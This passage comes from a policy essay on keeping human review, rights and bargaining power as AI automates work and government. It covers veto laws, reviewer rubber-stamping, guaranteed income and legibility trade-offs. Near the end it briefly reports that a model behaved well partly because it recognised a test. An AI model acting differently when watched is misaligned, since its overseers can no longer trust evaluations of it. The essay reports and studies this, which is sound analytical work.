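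The corroboration requirement is weaker than it looks, because the reviewer is allowed to use the same data the system used. Suppose a faulty tracker records that a delivery driver stood still for two hours. The system recommends firing her, and the reviewer sees the same two hours in the tracking data. He could interview her or look at her delivery receipts, but the law doesn't require him to. The law also doesn't set a minimum review time or level of training for reviewers, or mention protection for a reviewer who declines to corroborate.

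Employers may also argue about the word "primarily". An earlier bill used the same terms, and Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted that nobody had clearly defined the line between relying on a system solely and relying on it primarily. The governor vetoed that bill in 2025. It would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

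The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager four hours at $50 an hour, it costs $200, so an employer who expects to pay the penalty in fewer than two cases out of five saves money by skipping the review. The law also allows punitive damages in civil actions, which could make skipping reviews more expensive than doing them. Unions can waive the law in a contract that provides its own protection against management by algorithm.

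California applied a similar principle to medicine at the same time. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that another new law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment.

The EU AI Act covers many more decisions, but it usually doesn't require a person to approve them before they take effect. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

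The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it, although governments can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties until December 2027.

### Offices and property closed to AI

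Legislators can also stop AI systems from holding positions where they would make decisions in their own right. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood, without which a system can't own property or sign contracts in its own name. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would explicitly bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

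Such laws address Millidge's fear that AI systems will accumulate their own capital. They would also rule out companies like the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose, at least if the AI manager formally held the office.

Rules that require human directors and owners do little to ensure that people make the decisions. A human director can sign whatever an AI system drafts, and a human owner can let it trade her shares. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law might even let software that isn't a legal person control a limited liability company through the company's operating agreement. A regulator who wants human control therefore has to check who prepares and reviews decisions, as well as whose name is on the documents.

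### How often reviewers correct errors

Requirements for human review were common before anyone had shown that they worked. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on the subject and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight they require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable and lets agencies and developers shift blame to the staff who operate the systems.

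Experiments with newer AI systems give his first conclusion considerable support. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and access to a chatbot that was set up to give some wrong answers. Participants accepted the wrong answers about 73% of the time and overruled them about 20% of the time. They corrected fewer errors under a 30-second limit and more when they received small payments and immediate feedback. The participants were volunteers solving puzzles, so officials responsible for real cases may be more careful.

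Training professionals to use AI doesn't remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but for half the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received only sound advice. They must have rejected some of the bad advice, since following all of it would probably have lowered their scores much further.

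Reviewers may also fail to correct a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time.

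The effort it takes to refuse a suggestion also affects whether people accept it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions about images. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more of the wrong ones. An office can expect the same result if its reviewers can approve with one click but must write a page to justify a refusal.

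None of these experiments followed real officials over months of work, so they can't show what share of errors a particular office would catch. But the default would matter even if reviewers caught few errors. If the benefits official recognised only one mistake in five, 16 people would wrongly lose money in a week when cuts needed her consent, compared with 96 when cuts went ahead unless she stopped them. Under the consent rule, though, the remaining mistakes would stay in her queue, and she would eventually approve most of them.

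### How a veto becomes empty

A human veto has no effect if reviewers rubber-stamp whatever the system proposes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. The clearest signs of rubber-stamping are very short review times, identical notes in different files, and reviewers' failure to notice planted errors.

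One fix is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. This takes longer, but an office could do it for a random tenth of its files. Managers would also learn how often reviewers and the system disagree when neither has influenced the other.

A conscientious reviewer's veto can also be meaningless if an AI system filtered the options before she saw them. This is the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. Review times will look normal, and she may catch every planted error in the files she receives, so the problem can be found only by examining what the system rejected.

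The grants committee from the earlier example received ten applications after an AI system had rejected 390. An auditor could draw 40 of the rejected applications at random and mix them with shortlisted ones for the committee to judge. If the committee would have funded 8 of the 40, roughly 78 applications that it would have funded probably never reached it. The committee could then require that every batch include a few randomly chosen rejections and that the selection criteria not change without its consent. In decisions about benefit cuts, the system might offer the official only "reduce" or "end" the payment, so the official needs the right to choose an option that isn't on the list.

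The third cause is too many decisions per reviewer. An assessor who needs 20 minutes per file can handle 21 in a seven-hour day. If the system sends her 210, she has two minutes for each, even if her contract requires careful review. Managers can detect this without testing reviewers by comparing the number of decisions with the staff hours available.

People who get many permission requests from AI agents often respond by letting the agents act without asking. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent did this in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by monitoring its work and intervening rather than approving each action. That may be sensible for software that a programmer can restore, but not for a benefit cut that leaves someone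 unable to pay rent.

An office can limit how many cases each reviewer handles per day and hold the rest, as in the strong version of the benefits rule. If it can't afford enough reviewers, it can reserve fewer but larger decisions for humans. A human panel might test the rule behind 1,000 proposed cuts on a sample of 50 files and, if it finds the rule faulty, block all the cuts until someone corrects it. This uses reviewers' limited attention better, but the panel won't see an unusual case among the other 950, so each claimant still needs an appeal to a human.

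Green would require an agency to show evidence, before it adopts a system, that its staff can perform the oversight it promises, and to win approval through a public, democratic process. This applies a consent default to the system itself, so an agency that had never tested its reviewers would have to keep making the decisions without AI until it had.

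## Guaranteeing rights and income to people who are not needed

A human reviewer can block a wrongful benefit cut only if the law entitles the claimant to the benefit. People whose work no longer gives them any bargaining power may have only such entitlements to live on. They can rely on an unconditional right only if someone is obliged to pay, nonpayment can be challenged in court, and officials will carry out the court's order.

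### What makes a right unconditional in practice

A guarantee needs five things if it is to hold when a government would rather not honour it:

1. **Entrenchment.** A constitution protects a right better than a statute if changing it takes more than an ordinary majority. Amending South Africa's Bill of Rights takes two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.
2. **Money that politicians can't divert.** Alaska's constitution protects the state's oil fund but not the dividend, which politicians have cut.
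3. **Standing to sue.** This is legal permission to bring a case. Organisations should have it as well as individuals, because people without an income can rarely pay a lawyer.
4. **Courts that can order payment.** A judge who can only declare that the government broke the law leaves the claimant waiting for the government to act.
5. **Enforcers who obey the court.** Officials have to release the money, and the police must not help the government defy the ruling.

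Social Security, the American public pension, meets only some of these conditions. Congress doesn't have to approve the spending each year, so payments continue even when a budget dispute closes much of the government. But the pension is set by an ordinary statute. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled that a man who had paid contributions for 19 years had no property right to his benefits, so Congress could take them away. The pension's funding is also badly suited to automation, because most of it comes from a tax on wages.

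### Income, services, votes and property

| | Guaranteed income | Guaranteed services | Voting rights | Property rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Rare in constitutions | Common, but often limited by "available resources" | Common, though ordinary laws set many of the rules | Common, though governments can still tax |
| Funding | Large and continuous | Large, and needs staff and buildings | Small | Small: courts, police and registries |
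| Who can sue | Anyone underpaid | Often unclear who is owed what | Voters and parties | The owner |
| What a court can order | A sum of money | Usually a better plan | A recount or a new election | Return of the property, or compensation |
| Who must obey | Treasury and payment offices | Thousands of staff and suppliers | Election officials and the losing government | Police, banks and registries |

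A guaranteed income is the easiest guarantee for a court to enforce, because a judge only has to compare what the state owed with what it paid. But cash buys less if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy. If the guaranteed income rises by 10% while rents rise by 50%, tenants are poorer even though the government has kept its promise. A right to housing would protect them better, but it is harder to enforce because a judge can't build houses. This favours combining cash with a few services whose prices could rise faster than the guaranteed income, such as housing and energy.

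Votes cost little to provide and can protect the other rights, since voters can remove a government that cuts their income. Property rights only help people who own something, but courts have long experience of enforcing them, which is an argument for giving people assets as well as monthly payments.

### Basic needs in a constitution

Drago and Laine suggest in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments could prepare for mass unemployment with "constitutional requirements that governments meet basic needs". They give the idea one sentence and don't specify which needs, how much governments must provide or who could sue if they didn't. They also want faster courts and legislatures, because an executive using AI might act before either could respond.

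In June 2016, about 77% of Swiss voters rejected a related proposal. It would have put a basic income into the constitution but left the amount and the funding to parliament.

South Africa already has constitutional rights of this kind. Section 26 of its constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to take reasonable measures, "within its available resources", to achieve this progressively. Irene Grootboom's case became the best-known test of this right. She lived in a shack in Wallacedene, near Cape Town, where some people had waited seven years for subsidised housing. In 1998 she and her neighbours began moving onto vacant private land. In May 1999, workers bulldozed and burnt their homes in an eviction that the municipality funded.

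In *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom and Others* (2000), the Constitutional Court of South Africa held that Irene Grootboom and the other claimants could not claim housing on demand. Judges would ask whether the government had a reasonable housing programme, not whether it could have spent the money better. The local programme failed this test because it offered no relief to people in desperate need. The court declared that the state had to devise and fund such relief, but set no amount or deadline. It left monitoring to the Human Rights Commission.

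Lawyers supporting the residents had argued for a "minimum core", a basic level of each right that a state must make every effort to meet first. The court said it didn't have enough information to define one for housing. The drafters of a basic-needs clause could avoid this problem by writing the minimum into the text.

Two weeks before the judgment, the court had made a much more precise order, after the residents complained that the authorities had not delivered the temporary help they had offered. *Grootboom and Others v Government of the Republic of South Africa* (2000) required the municipality to install 20 permanent toilets and 20 taps by 15 December. The province had to pay for them and provide building material worth R760 for each of 263 households. Both authorities had to report to the court by 6 November. The parties had agreed these terms, so the order doesn't show that judges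 would impose such detail on an unwilling government. But compliance was easy to check, because anyone could visit the sports ground where the residents were living and count the taps. Grootboom was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

### A guarantee capped by its budget

In 2020, South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for people without other support. It is now worth R370 a month, or roughly $20. The High Court in Pretoria found parts of the scheme unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025).

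The regulations capped total payments at the budgeted amount, so people with approved claims could go unpaid once the money ran out. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports that the judge found officials had stayed within the budget by keeping out people who qualified, using procedural barriers such as online-only applications and flawed database checks. Kelle Howson, of the Institute for Economic Justice, said the Treasury had set the budget without estimating how many people would be eligible.

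The government appealed, warning that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Paying R370 a month to the roughly nine million people now approved costs about R40 billion a year. The warning deserves weight, because court-ordered spending on this scale affects what the government can spend on schools and hospitals.

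The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 but had not ruled by 25 November. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government would not settle its wider basic income policy until the court ruled. Claimants who won in January 2025 had by then waited 22 months for a final answer, which supports Drago and Laine's call for faster courts.

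South Africa has entrenched rights, organisations that can sue and judges willing to rule against ministers. The grant's main weakness is its funding. A constitution could address this by guaranteeing each adult a share of national output instead of whatever the budget allows. If the share were 15% of output per person and output were £40,000 per person, each adult would be entitled to £6,000 a year. The payment would double if output doubled, and fall to £5,400 if output fell by 10%. Growiec and colleagues use the same reasoning in proposing to link a basic income to capital income. Ministers would have less room to argue about what they could afford, although the rule would also need a minimum payment for a deep slump.

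### Why a state might stop paying

Even a well-drafted right, constitutional or not, depends on someone being able to punish a government that violates it. A government that no longer needs its people's work, taxes or obedience loses little by violating their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution can deepen this weakness by making people dependent on the state that pays them. Suppose a worker pays £9,000 a year in tax and uses public services worth £6,000. The state would lose £3,000 a year if she left the country. After AI replaces her, she earns nothing and receives £20,000 a year in cash and services. The state would now save £20,000 a year by abandoning her, while she would lose everything she lives on. A sales tax would recover some of the cash when she spent it, but that money came from the state, so paying the tax would give her no leverage.

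Kulveit and colleagues also expect the state to face pressure to automate its own work. AI systems cost less than officials and, if the government successfully controls them, don't refuse orders on grounds of conscience. Rival states may gain an advantage by using them first. At the same time, the link between paying taxes and having a say in government weakens.

The argument is a reason to design the payment system carefully, not to withhold the payments. Someone who has already lost her wages needs an income, and refusing it would leave her with even less power. A legislature could divide the £20,000 between a national payment, local services and assets that people own, so that no single office could cut off everything. A government that controlled the courts and police could still take over all three, but it would have to do so more openly.

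### What oil states show

Governments funded mainly by oil are the closest existing test of what happens when rulers need their people less. Political scientists disagree about the result. In an earlier essay, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago quotes Eibl and Hertog's summary of two opposing predictions: rulers either spend oil money on generous welfare to buy popular support, or keep it and neglect the population. Both have happened, the first in Oman and the second in Equatorial Guinea.

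People can also receive generous payments without gaining political power. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those where oil exports made up a larger share of the economy tended to be less democratic five years later, after allowing for income and other differences. This pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers tax less and spend more on patronage, it pays for stronger security forces, and it can produce growth without moving people into the education and jobs that help them organise. AI revenue could have all three effects.

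Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries that depend on oil may differ from others in lasting ways, such as having had weak institutions before they produced oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past to see whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. Their data for some countries went back to the nineteenth century. They also checked whether these countries fell behind similar ones without such resources. They found no general increase in authoritarian rule, and some of their results pointed towards more democracy.

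Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect had changed during that long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil. After governments nationalised the industry, the money went to rulers, and from then on oil did appear to help autocrats survive. If Andersen and Ross are right, the important question about AI is whether its profits reach the state, as a large public fund or tax would ensure. But most of this research concerns autocracies that failed to become democratic, so it is weaker evidence that an established democracy would abandon its citizens.

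Norway is the usual counterexample. Its government puts oil revenue into a fund and, under a guideline adopted in 2001, aims to spend only the expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year. The guideline isn't in the constitution, but successive governments have broadly kept to it. Drago lists Norway among states that get most of their earnings from resources, which overstates its dependence. Taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most of the budget, and the fund covers roughly a fifth to a quarter. Norway shows that strong institutions can restrain a government with oil money, but its government still needs its citizens to work.

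### Why rights might last anyway

Institutions can outlast the interests that created them because officials follow rules partly out of habit and conviction, and because each expects the others to follow them too. In 2004 South Africa's Constitutional Court required the government to extend social grants to permanent residents, who could not vote in national elections. States also support people who will never repay the cost, such as those with severe lifelong disabilities, though many voters have relatives who need that support.

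Clear wording can strengthen such habits. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that citizens can restrain a ruler only if they react together, and to do that they must agree on what counts as a violation. People may argue for years over whether support is "adequate", but they will all notice if £500 fails to arrive on the first of the month. Their reaction will still achieve little unless the government needs some of the people who object. A country that relies on rights therefore has good reason to keep human judges, treasury officials and soldiers even after AI could do their jobs.

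Rights can also change who has power later. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), Andrea Campbell traced how Social Security made older Americans more politically active and how they used their influence to defend the programme. People who already have votes, savings and a guaranteed income can organise against a cut more easily than people who have to win all three from a government that no longer needs them. *Position* likewise urges governments to pass redistributive taxes while they still have an incentive to.

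Neither reply shows that rights would last indefinitely. Drago and Laine themselves doubt that institutional solutions alone would be stable, partly because people might lose their influence before reformers finished their work, so they want to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. Their doubt is a reason to support rights with other measures, but rights would still be needed, because no amount of training will keep everyone employable if AI can do every job better.

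### Signs that a guarantee is weakening

A government can weaken a right for years without repealing it, and South Africa's SRD grant shows several signs of this. The first three figures below come from the organisations suing the state, as reported in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), so the government may dispute them.

| Sign | South Africa's grant |
|---|---|
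| The amount falls behind prices | R370 a month, but over R470 if it had kept up with inflation since 2020 |
| People with approved claims don't get paid | 10–15% each month |
| Claiming becomes harder | Online-only applications shut out roughly 14% of eligible people |
| Ministers call the right temporary | The state still did so years after payments began |
| The government loses in court but doesn't comply | It appealed against the January 2025 ruling instead |

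A rising cost of living can reduce what a grant buys even if the official amount doesn't fall. In June 2026, 14 basic foods that Daily Maverick tracks cost R414.86, R44.86 more than the monthly grant.

Other warning signs may appear before payments are affected. Drago suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States. A steep rise from those levels would be a warning. Another warning would be a government replacing police officers and soldiers with systems under its sole command. A government could also weaken voting rights without cancelling an election, by moving decisions to bodies that voters can't remove.

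Each month, an independent office could publish how many people the state owed a payment, how many received it on time and how much food and rent it covered. If the payment fell below the legal minimum, the law could require the treasury to make up the difference automatically, so that people who had run out of money would not have to win a lawsuit first.

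## Where the two agendas conflict

Policies that protect people's understanding often take away some of their bargaining power, and policies that protect their bargaining power can make institutions harder to understand. For example, an independent office that reports whether a guaranteed income arrives on time needs a list of everyone entitled to it. The public learns from the office's figures whether the government is paying, but the government learns from the list who depends on it and where they live. Better design removes a few of these conflicts and makes the rest less severe.

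### Written-down work is easier to automate

An auditor who wants to follow an office's decisions will usually ask the staff to write down how they make them. The employer can then use those notes to train a cheaper worker or an AI system.

Managers knew the value of such records long before AI. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911) described the knowledge that workmen passed on by word of mouth as their "principal asset". Foremen knew less than their workers combined, so employers had to win the workers' cooperation with higher pay, promotion or better conditions. Taylor wanted managers to collect this knowledge and reduce it to rules that would "replace the judgment of the individual workman". By his account, labourers at the Bethlehem Steel Company loaded an average of 12.5 tons of iron a day for $1.15. He offered one of them $1.85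 to load 47 tons exactly as instructed, which meant nearly four times the output for about 60% more pay. Historians have disputed parts of this story, but it shows how Taylor expected employers and workers to share the gains.

The French sociologist Michel Crozier noticed an opposing tendency. He argued in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) that as organisations become more standardised and predictable, they also depend more on the people they can't do without. His best-known example comes from France's state tobacco monopoly, where rules covered almost everything in the factories except machine breakdowns. The maintenance workers explained nothing to the machine operators, removed the blueprints and repair instructions from the plants, and adjusted each machine to settings that only they knew. Supervisors could neither check their work nor do it themselves, so the maintenance workers had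 far more power than their rank suggested.

Drago and Laine offer similar advice for the age of AI. If AI can process any information cheaply, the information itself is what's scarce, so they want people and small businesses to control their own data and keep it away from the large AI companies. People could run open models instead of those companies' services, keep data off the public internet while it is still useful, or even obscure it. Drago and Laine would let people sell data, provided they don't permanently give up an advantage for too little.

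Employers have begun to record their staff for AI training. Business Insider reported in 2025 that xAI had asked employees to film their own facial expressions to help train its chatbot, Grok. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record how its US employees work by capturing their keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements. Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that the company wanted to build AI agents to perform work tasks autonomously. A memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

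Employees could not opt out at first, and some feared that the data would help Meta replace them. In May, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, about 10% of its workforce. After more than 1,500 employees signed a petition, the company let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. It suspended the programme only after an engineer discovered that staff across the company could open the data, which included private conversations. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, reports that participation would be optional if Meta resumed the programme. The case shows what an employer can collect, but because Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings, it does not show that anyone lost a job because of them.

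The bargaining example shows why workers might sell such recordings for too little. Before AI, the worker earned 45 and the firm 55. AI then shifted 22.5 of her pay to the firm. If the firm could build the AI only by recording her, she would want at least 22.5 in return, which is everything the firm would gain. But if the firm employed 100 such workers and needed to record any ten of them, her refusal would not protect her pay. She and her colleagues might then accept even a very small payment.

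A union that could refuse on behalf of all 100 would have no reason to agree unless the AI also made the work more productive. If joint output rose to 145, agreement would add 145 − 20 − 75 = 50 per worker. Split equally, that would still leave each worker earning 20 + 25 = 45, while the firm's income per worker would rise from 55 to 75 + 25 = 100. The two sides could share the firm's gain of 45 through a royalty.

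Written instructions never capture a job completely, which limits how much an employer can learn from them. *Stewards of the Organization* (Reiss-Sorokin, 2023) notes that studies of repair work have pointed to a gap between how organisations prescribe the work and how people do it. Workers have long used that gap in disputes by following every rule exactly, which can bring a workplace almost to a halt. But software that records keystrokes can pick up habits that nobody wrote down, so the gap protects workers less than it did in Taylor's time.

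Secrecy isn't a good general solution either. The tobacco monopoly's machine operators depended on colleagues who would tell them nothing, and a hospital can't let the repair instructions for its ventilators disappear. A law could instead let auditors read records of how staff reach decisions, while forbidding the employer to train AI on those records without a collective agreement. This would ease the conflict but not remove it, because a manager can still learn from a written procedure, and outsiders will struggle to detect what a company has used as training data.

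### Better-understood systems get more work

Some people keep their jobs because nobody can explain the decisions an AI system would make in their place. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that organisations keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they can't set firm limits on its errors. He adds that the law is a barrier in mortgage lending, since lenders have to be able to explain their decisions. He wants Anthropic to use interpretability to win customers in industries where explanations are especially valuable. If Anthropic succeeds, the research that lets auditors check mortgage decisions could also let banks replace the people who make them.

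Suppose a benefits office handles 5,000 cases a month and delegates as many as it can to an AI system without exceeding 10 uncorrected errors a month. The system gets 2% of its cases wrong and the overseers catch half of those errors, so 1% of its decisions remain wrong and the office delegates 1,000 cases. If better explanations let the overseers catch 90% of the errors, only 0.2% of the decisions remain wrong, and the office can delegate all 5,000. There are still 10 uncorrected errors a month, but the office has used the improvement in oversight to replace the staff who decided the other 4,000 cases.

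Amodei gives no figures for how much work opacity keeps AI from doing, and his company would profit from removing the barrier. Many firms already use AI even though nobody can fully explain how an advanced model works, so opacity seems to protect jobs mainly where the law requires reasons for decisions or where mistakes are very expensive. That protection may not last long, since Anthropic's goal in the essay was to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

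Keeping AI systems opaque is a poor way to protect jobs. A bank might persuade its regulator to accept a plausible explanation of a system's decisions instead of a true one, and then replace its loan officers. Borrowers would lose both the loan officer and the chance to find out how the system decides. Interpretability can also slow delegation by exposing faults. Anthropic's researchers found that a model had behaved well partly because it recognised a test, which gave customers a reason to delegate less to it.

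A legislature can weaken the link between understanding a system and delegating to it by deciding separately how well people must understand the system and how much it may decide. For example, a rule that a loan officer must consent to every refusal can stay in force after the lender's model becomes explainable. But lenders will lobby harder against the rule then, especially if its supporters defended it by arguing that nobody understood the model. Supporters would do better to argue from the start that borrowers need someone with the authority to make an exception. Even then, the rule only eases the conflict, because each improvement in understanding makes the human role look more expensive.

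### Vetoes add layers

A veto protects someone's influence, but it also adds a step that outsiders have to understand. In *Kludgeocracy*, the political scientist Steven Teles (2012) compares the accumulation of such steps in the United States to a program full of "kludges", clumsy patches that work for the time being. Enough kludges make a program hard to understand and likely to crash, and Teles thinks American public policy has reached that state. He cites an estimate that people and businesses spend 6.1 billion hours a year meeting tax filing requirements.

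Teles argues that vetoes can make government more complicated, because whoever controls a veto point can demand concessions before letting a proposal through. Often they demand that the proposal leave an existing programme alone, so Congress adds new rules on top of the old ones instead of replacing them. Shared control also makes it harder to know whom to blame. Before Hurricane Katrina, for example, federal and local bodies jointly ran the flood defences of New Orleans, and a senator later found confusion about who was in charge of the levees.

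An AI system that awards benefits could become just as hard to follow. Suppose a union, a privacy regulator and three ministries must all approve its rules, and each insists on one exception. A claimant could then fall into any of 2⁵ = 32 groups, depending on which exceptions apply. Each exception might be reasonable, but few claimants could work out what they were owed.

Complexity also gives leverage to the people who understand it. According to Teles, American agencies handed so much work to contractors that the contractors came to hold the knowledge the government needed and became "nearly indispensable". They then had the money and the motive to keep programmes complicated. Like the tobacco monopoly's maintenance workers, they gained power by knowing what their employer did not. A government that wants to keep people necessary should therefore consider which people its policies make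 necessary and who loses as a result.

*Kludgeocracy* is a short essay about legislation and relies on examples from one country. Its argument applies more to bodies that approve the design of a whole system than to an official who can only approve or reject one person's benefit cut, since she can't trade her consent for a new exception.

Teles wants fewer veto points, one level of government in charge of each problem, and official estimates of what new laws will cost the people who have to comply. For AI, a legislature could give a single body the veto over each system and require it to accept or reject a proposal as a whole. This would largely remove the conflict over individual decisions but only ease the conflict over a system's design, because a supplier or a minister can capture one body more easily than several, and the usual protection against capture is another veto.

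### A few inspected systems or many private ones

Inspectors can learn far more about each AI system when there are fewer systems to audit. If they can carry out 100 thorough audits a year, they can audit five systems 20 times each in a year, but would need a century to audit 10,000 systems once. But Drago and Laine want individuals and small businesses to adapt models to their own knowledge and judgement, because wide ownership makes it harder for a few companies to gain power over everyone else. Each adaptation can change how a model behaves, so auditing only the original is not enough.

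Relying on a few systems is risky too, because many organisations then make the same mistakes. Suppose five employers use five different systems, each of which wrongly rejects a good applicant one time in five. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%. If the employers all use the same system, the chance is 20%, because a single error rejects her everywhere. With real systems, the chance is somewhere in between, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

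When there are few suppliers, they may also resist inspection. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, argue that near-monopoly platforms have made hierarchy harder to see. A company decides what its algorithm should maximise, such as the time people spend scrolling, but the results look like users' free choices. Such companies dislike making even small changes at a regulator's request, because these might set a precedent. A government that can run its benefits office on only one company's system also has no good alternative when an inspector finds a fault. Inspectors therefore need competing suppliers if their findings are to lead to changes.

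Ownership can sometimes be spread without using many different systems. Thousands of people can run their own copies of one openly published model, which inspectors then need to study only once. Regulators could also let the models differ but standardise other things, such as the format of decision records and the tests that every adapted version must pass. Small businesses could run the tests themselves, and inspectors could check a random sample.

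These compromises reduce the conflict considerably, but copies of one model still share its flaws. Criminals can also adapt a published model as easily as a small business can. Drago and Laine therefore want wider access to come with better defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

### When governments read their citizens

Legibility can also be a way to control people. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the word for the simplified picture of a society that its government needs to administer it. As Farrell and Fourcade summarise his argument, states imposed surnames to tax individuals, and planners redesigned the streets of Paris to make the city easier to control. One of Scott's starkest examples is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in 1941, under German occupation, with a dot for every ten Jews. He pointed out that officials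 could in principle have used the same information to feed people instead of deporting them.

Farrell and Fourcade think machine learning has made it harder for people to resist such classification. American lenders used to refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone who looked at a map could see it. After the law prohibited this, lenders turned to individual credit scores, and later to signals as obscure as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People can dispute a category or organise against it only if they know it exists.

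To explain its decisions, the government may have to keep more records about the public. An appeal judge can follow a benefits claim more easily if the claimant's medical and financial history is in one readable file, but officials could also search such files for people who might cause trouble. A claimant who fears losing her benefit may then stay away from protests and so lose some of her bargaining power.

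A person wouldn't be safer without any record, because a state can't pay an income to someone it can't identify. South Africa's SRD grant excluded some eligible people because official databases were wrong about them. Scott also accepted that governments need good information to detect epidemics.

It is more useful to limit what officials can learn and to show citizens when officials look up their data. Drago and Laine suggest anonymous tokens that would let people prove they are human without handing over their biometric data. A benefits office could use these tokens to make sure nobody claimed twice. Estonia already lets residents check online which public bodies have looked up their data in participating registers. These tools ease the conflict as long as the government respects them, but a government that controls the registers can exempt its police or switch the tracking off.

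### Both agendas give up efficiency

Understandable AI may perform worse than the best opaque system, and requiring humans to do work usually costs more than automating it. A company or country that accepts both disadvantages risks losing business or military power to rivals that accept neither.

Amodei argues that a country with a one- or two-year lead in AI could use part of that time for interpretability research, to learn to understand its systems before building more powerful ones. If the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, he thinks, their rivalry would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". He uses this argument to support limits on chip exports to China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

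How long a lead lasts depends on how much speed a country gives up. A country that is 18 months ahead and slows down by a quarter makes nine months' progress a year while its rival makes twelve, so its lead shrinks by three months a year and lasts six years. If it slows down by half, the lead lasts three years. The rival might also catch up faster by copying. Model testing and human review both use up the same lead, so the two agendas compete for it even where their measures don't conflict.

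Competition weakens human bargaining power more than human understanding. A company has its own reasons to understand its AI systems, because it can then fix faults and sell to customers who need explanations. It has much less reason to remain dependent on people who could strike. Without regulation, companies will therefore probably maintain some understanding, mostly among their own engineers and managers, but preserve very little human bargaining power.

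Common rules can reduce the disadvantage, which eases the conflict without removing it. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who sells an AI system in the EU, so American and European developers face the same costs there. The Act doesn't help European companies when they compete in other markets, or governments that compete militarily.

### Measures that serve both agendas

Some measures avoid much of the trade-off because they give the same people both knowledge and a way to use it.

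| Measure | What people can find out | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' representatives can read the software's logs | Whether a machine is doing work reserved for people | Go to arbitration or withhold their labour |
| Payments continue until the office gives adequate reasons | Why the office wants to cut a benefit | Make the office pay for an inadequate explanation |
| A named reviewer sees the full file and must consent | Whether the evidence supports the decision | Block it |
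| The office owns its records and can change suppliers | How past versions of the system reached decisions | Leave a supplier that refuses inspection |
| Staff regularly work without AI | How to do the job and recognise the system's errors | Keep the service running if the system fails or the supplier raises its price |

Having staff decide some cases without AI deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose a benefits officer needs 10 minutes per case with AI and 30 without. If staff decide one case in ten without it, the average rises to 12 minutes, so the office needs 20% more staff time. But the office keeps people who can detect the system's errors, and it can credibly threaten to do without the supplier. The staff also keep some leverage over the office, because the office would need them if the system failed.

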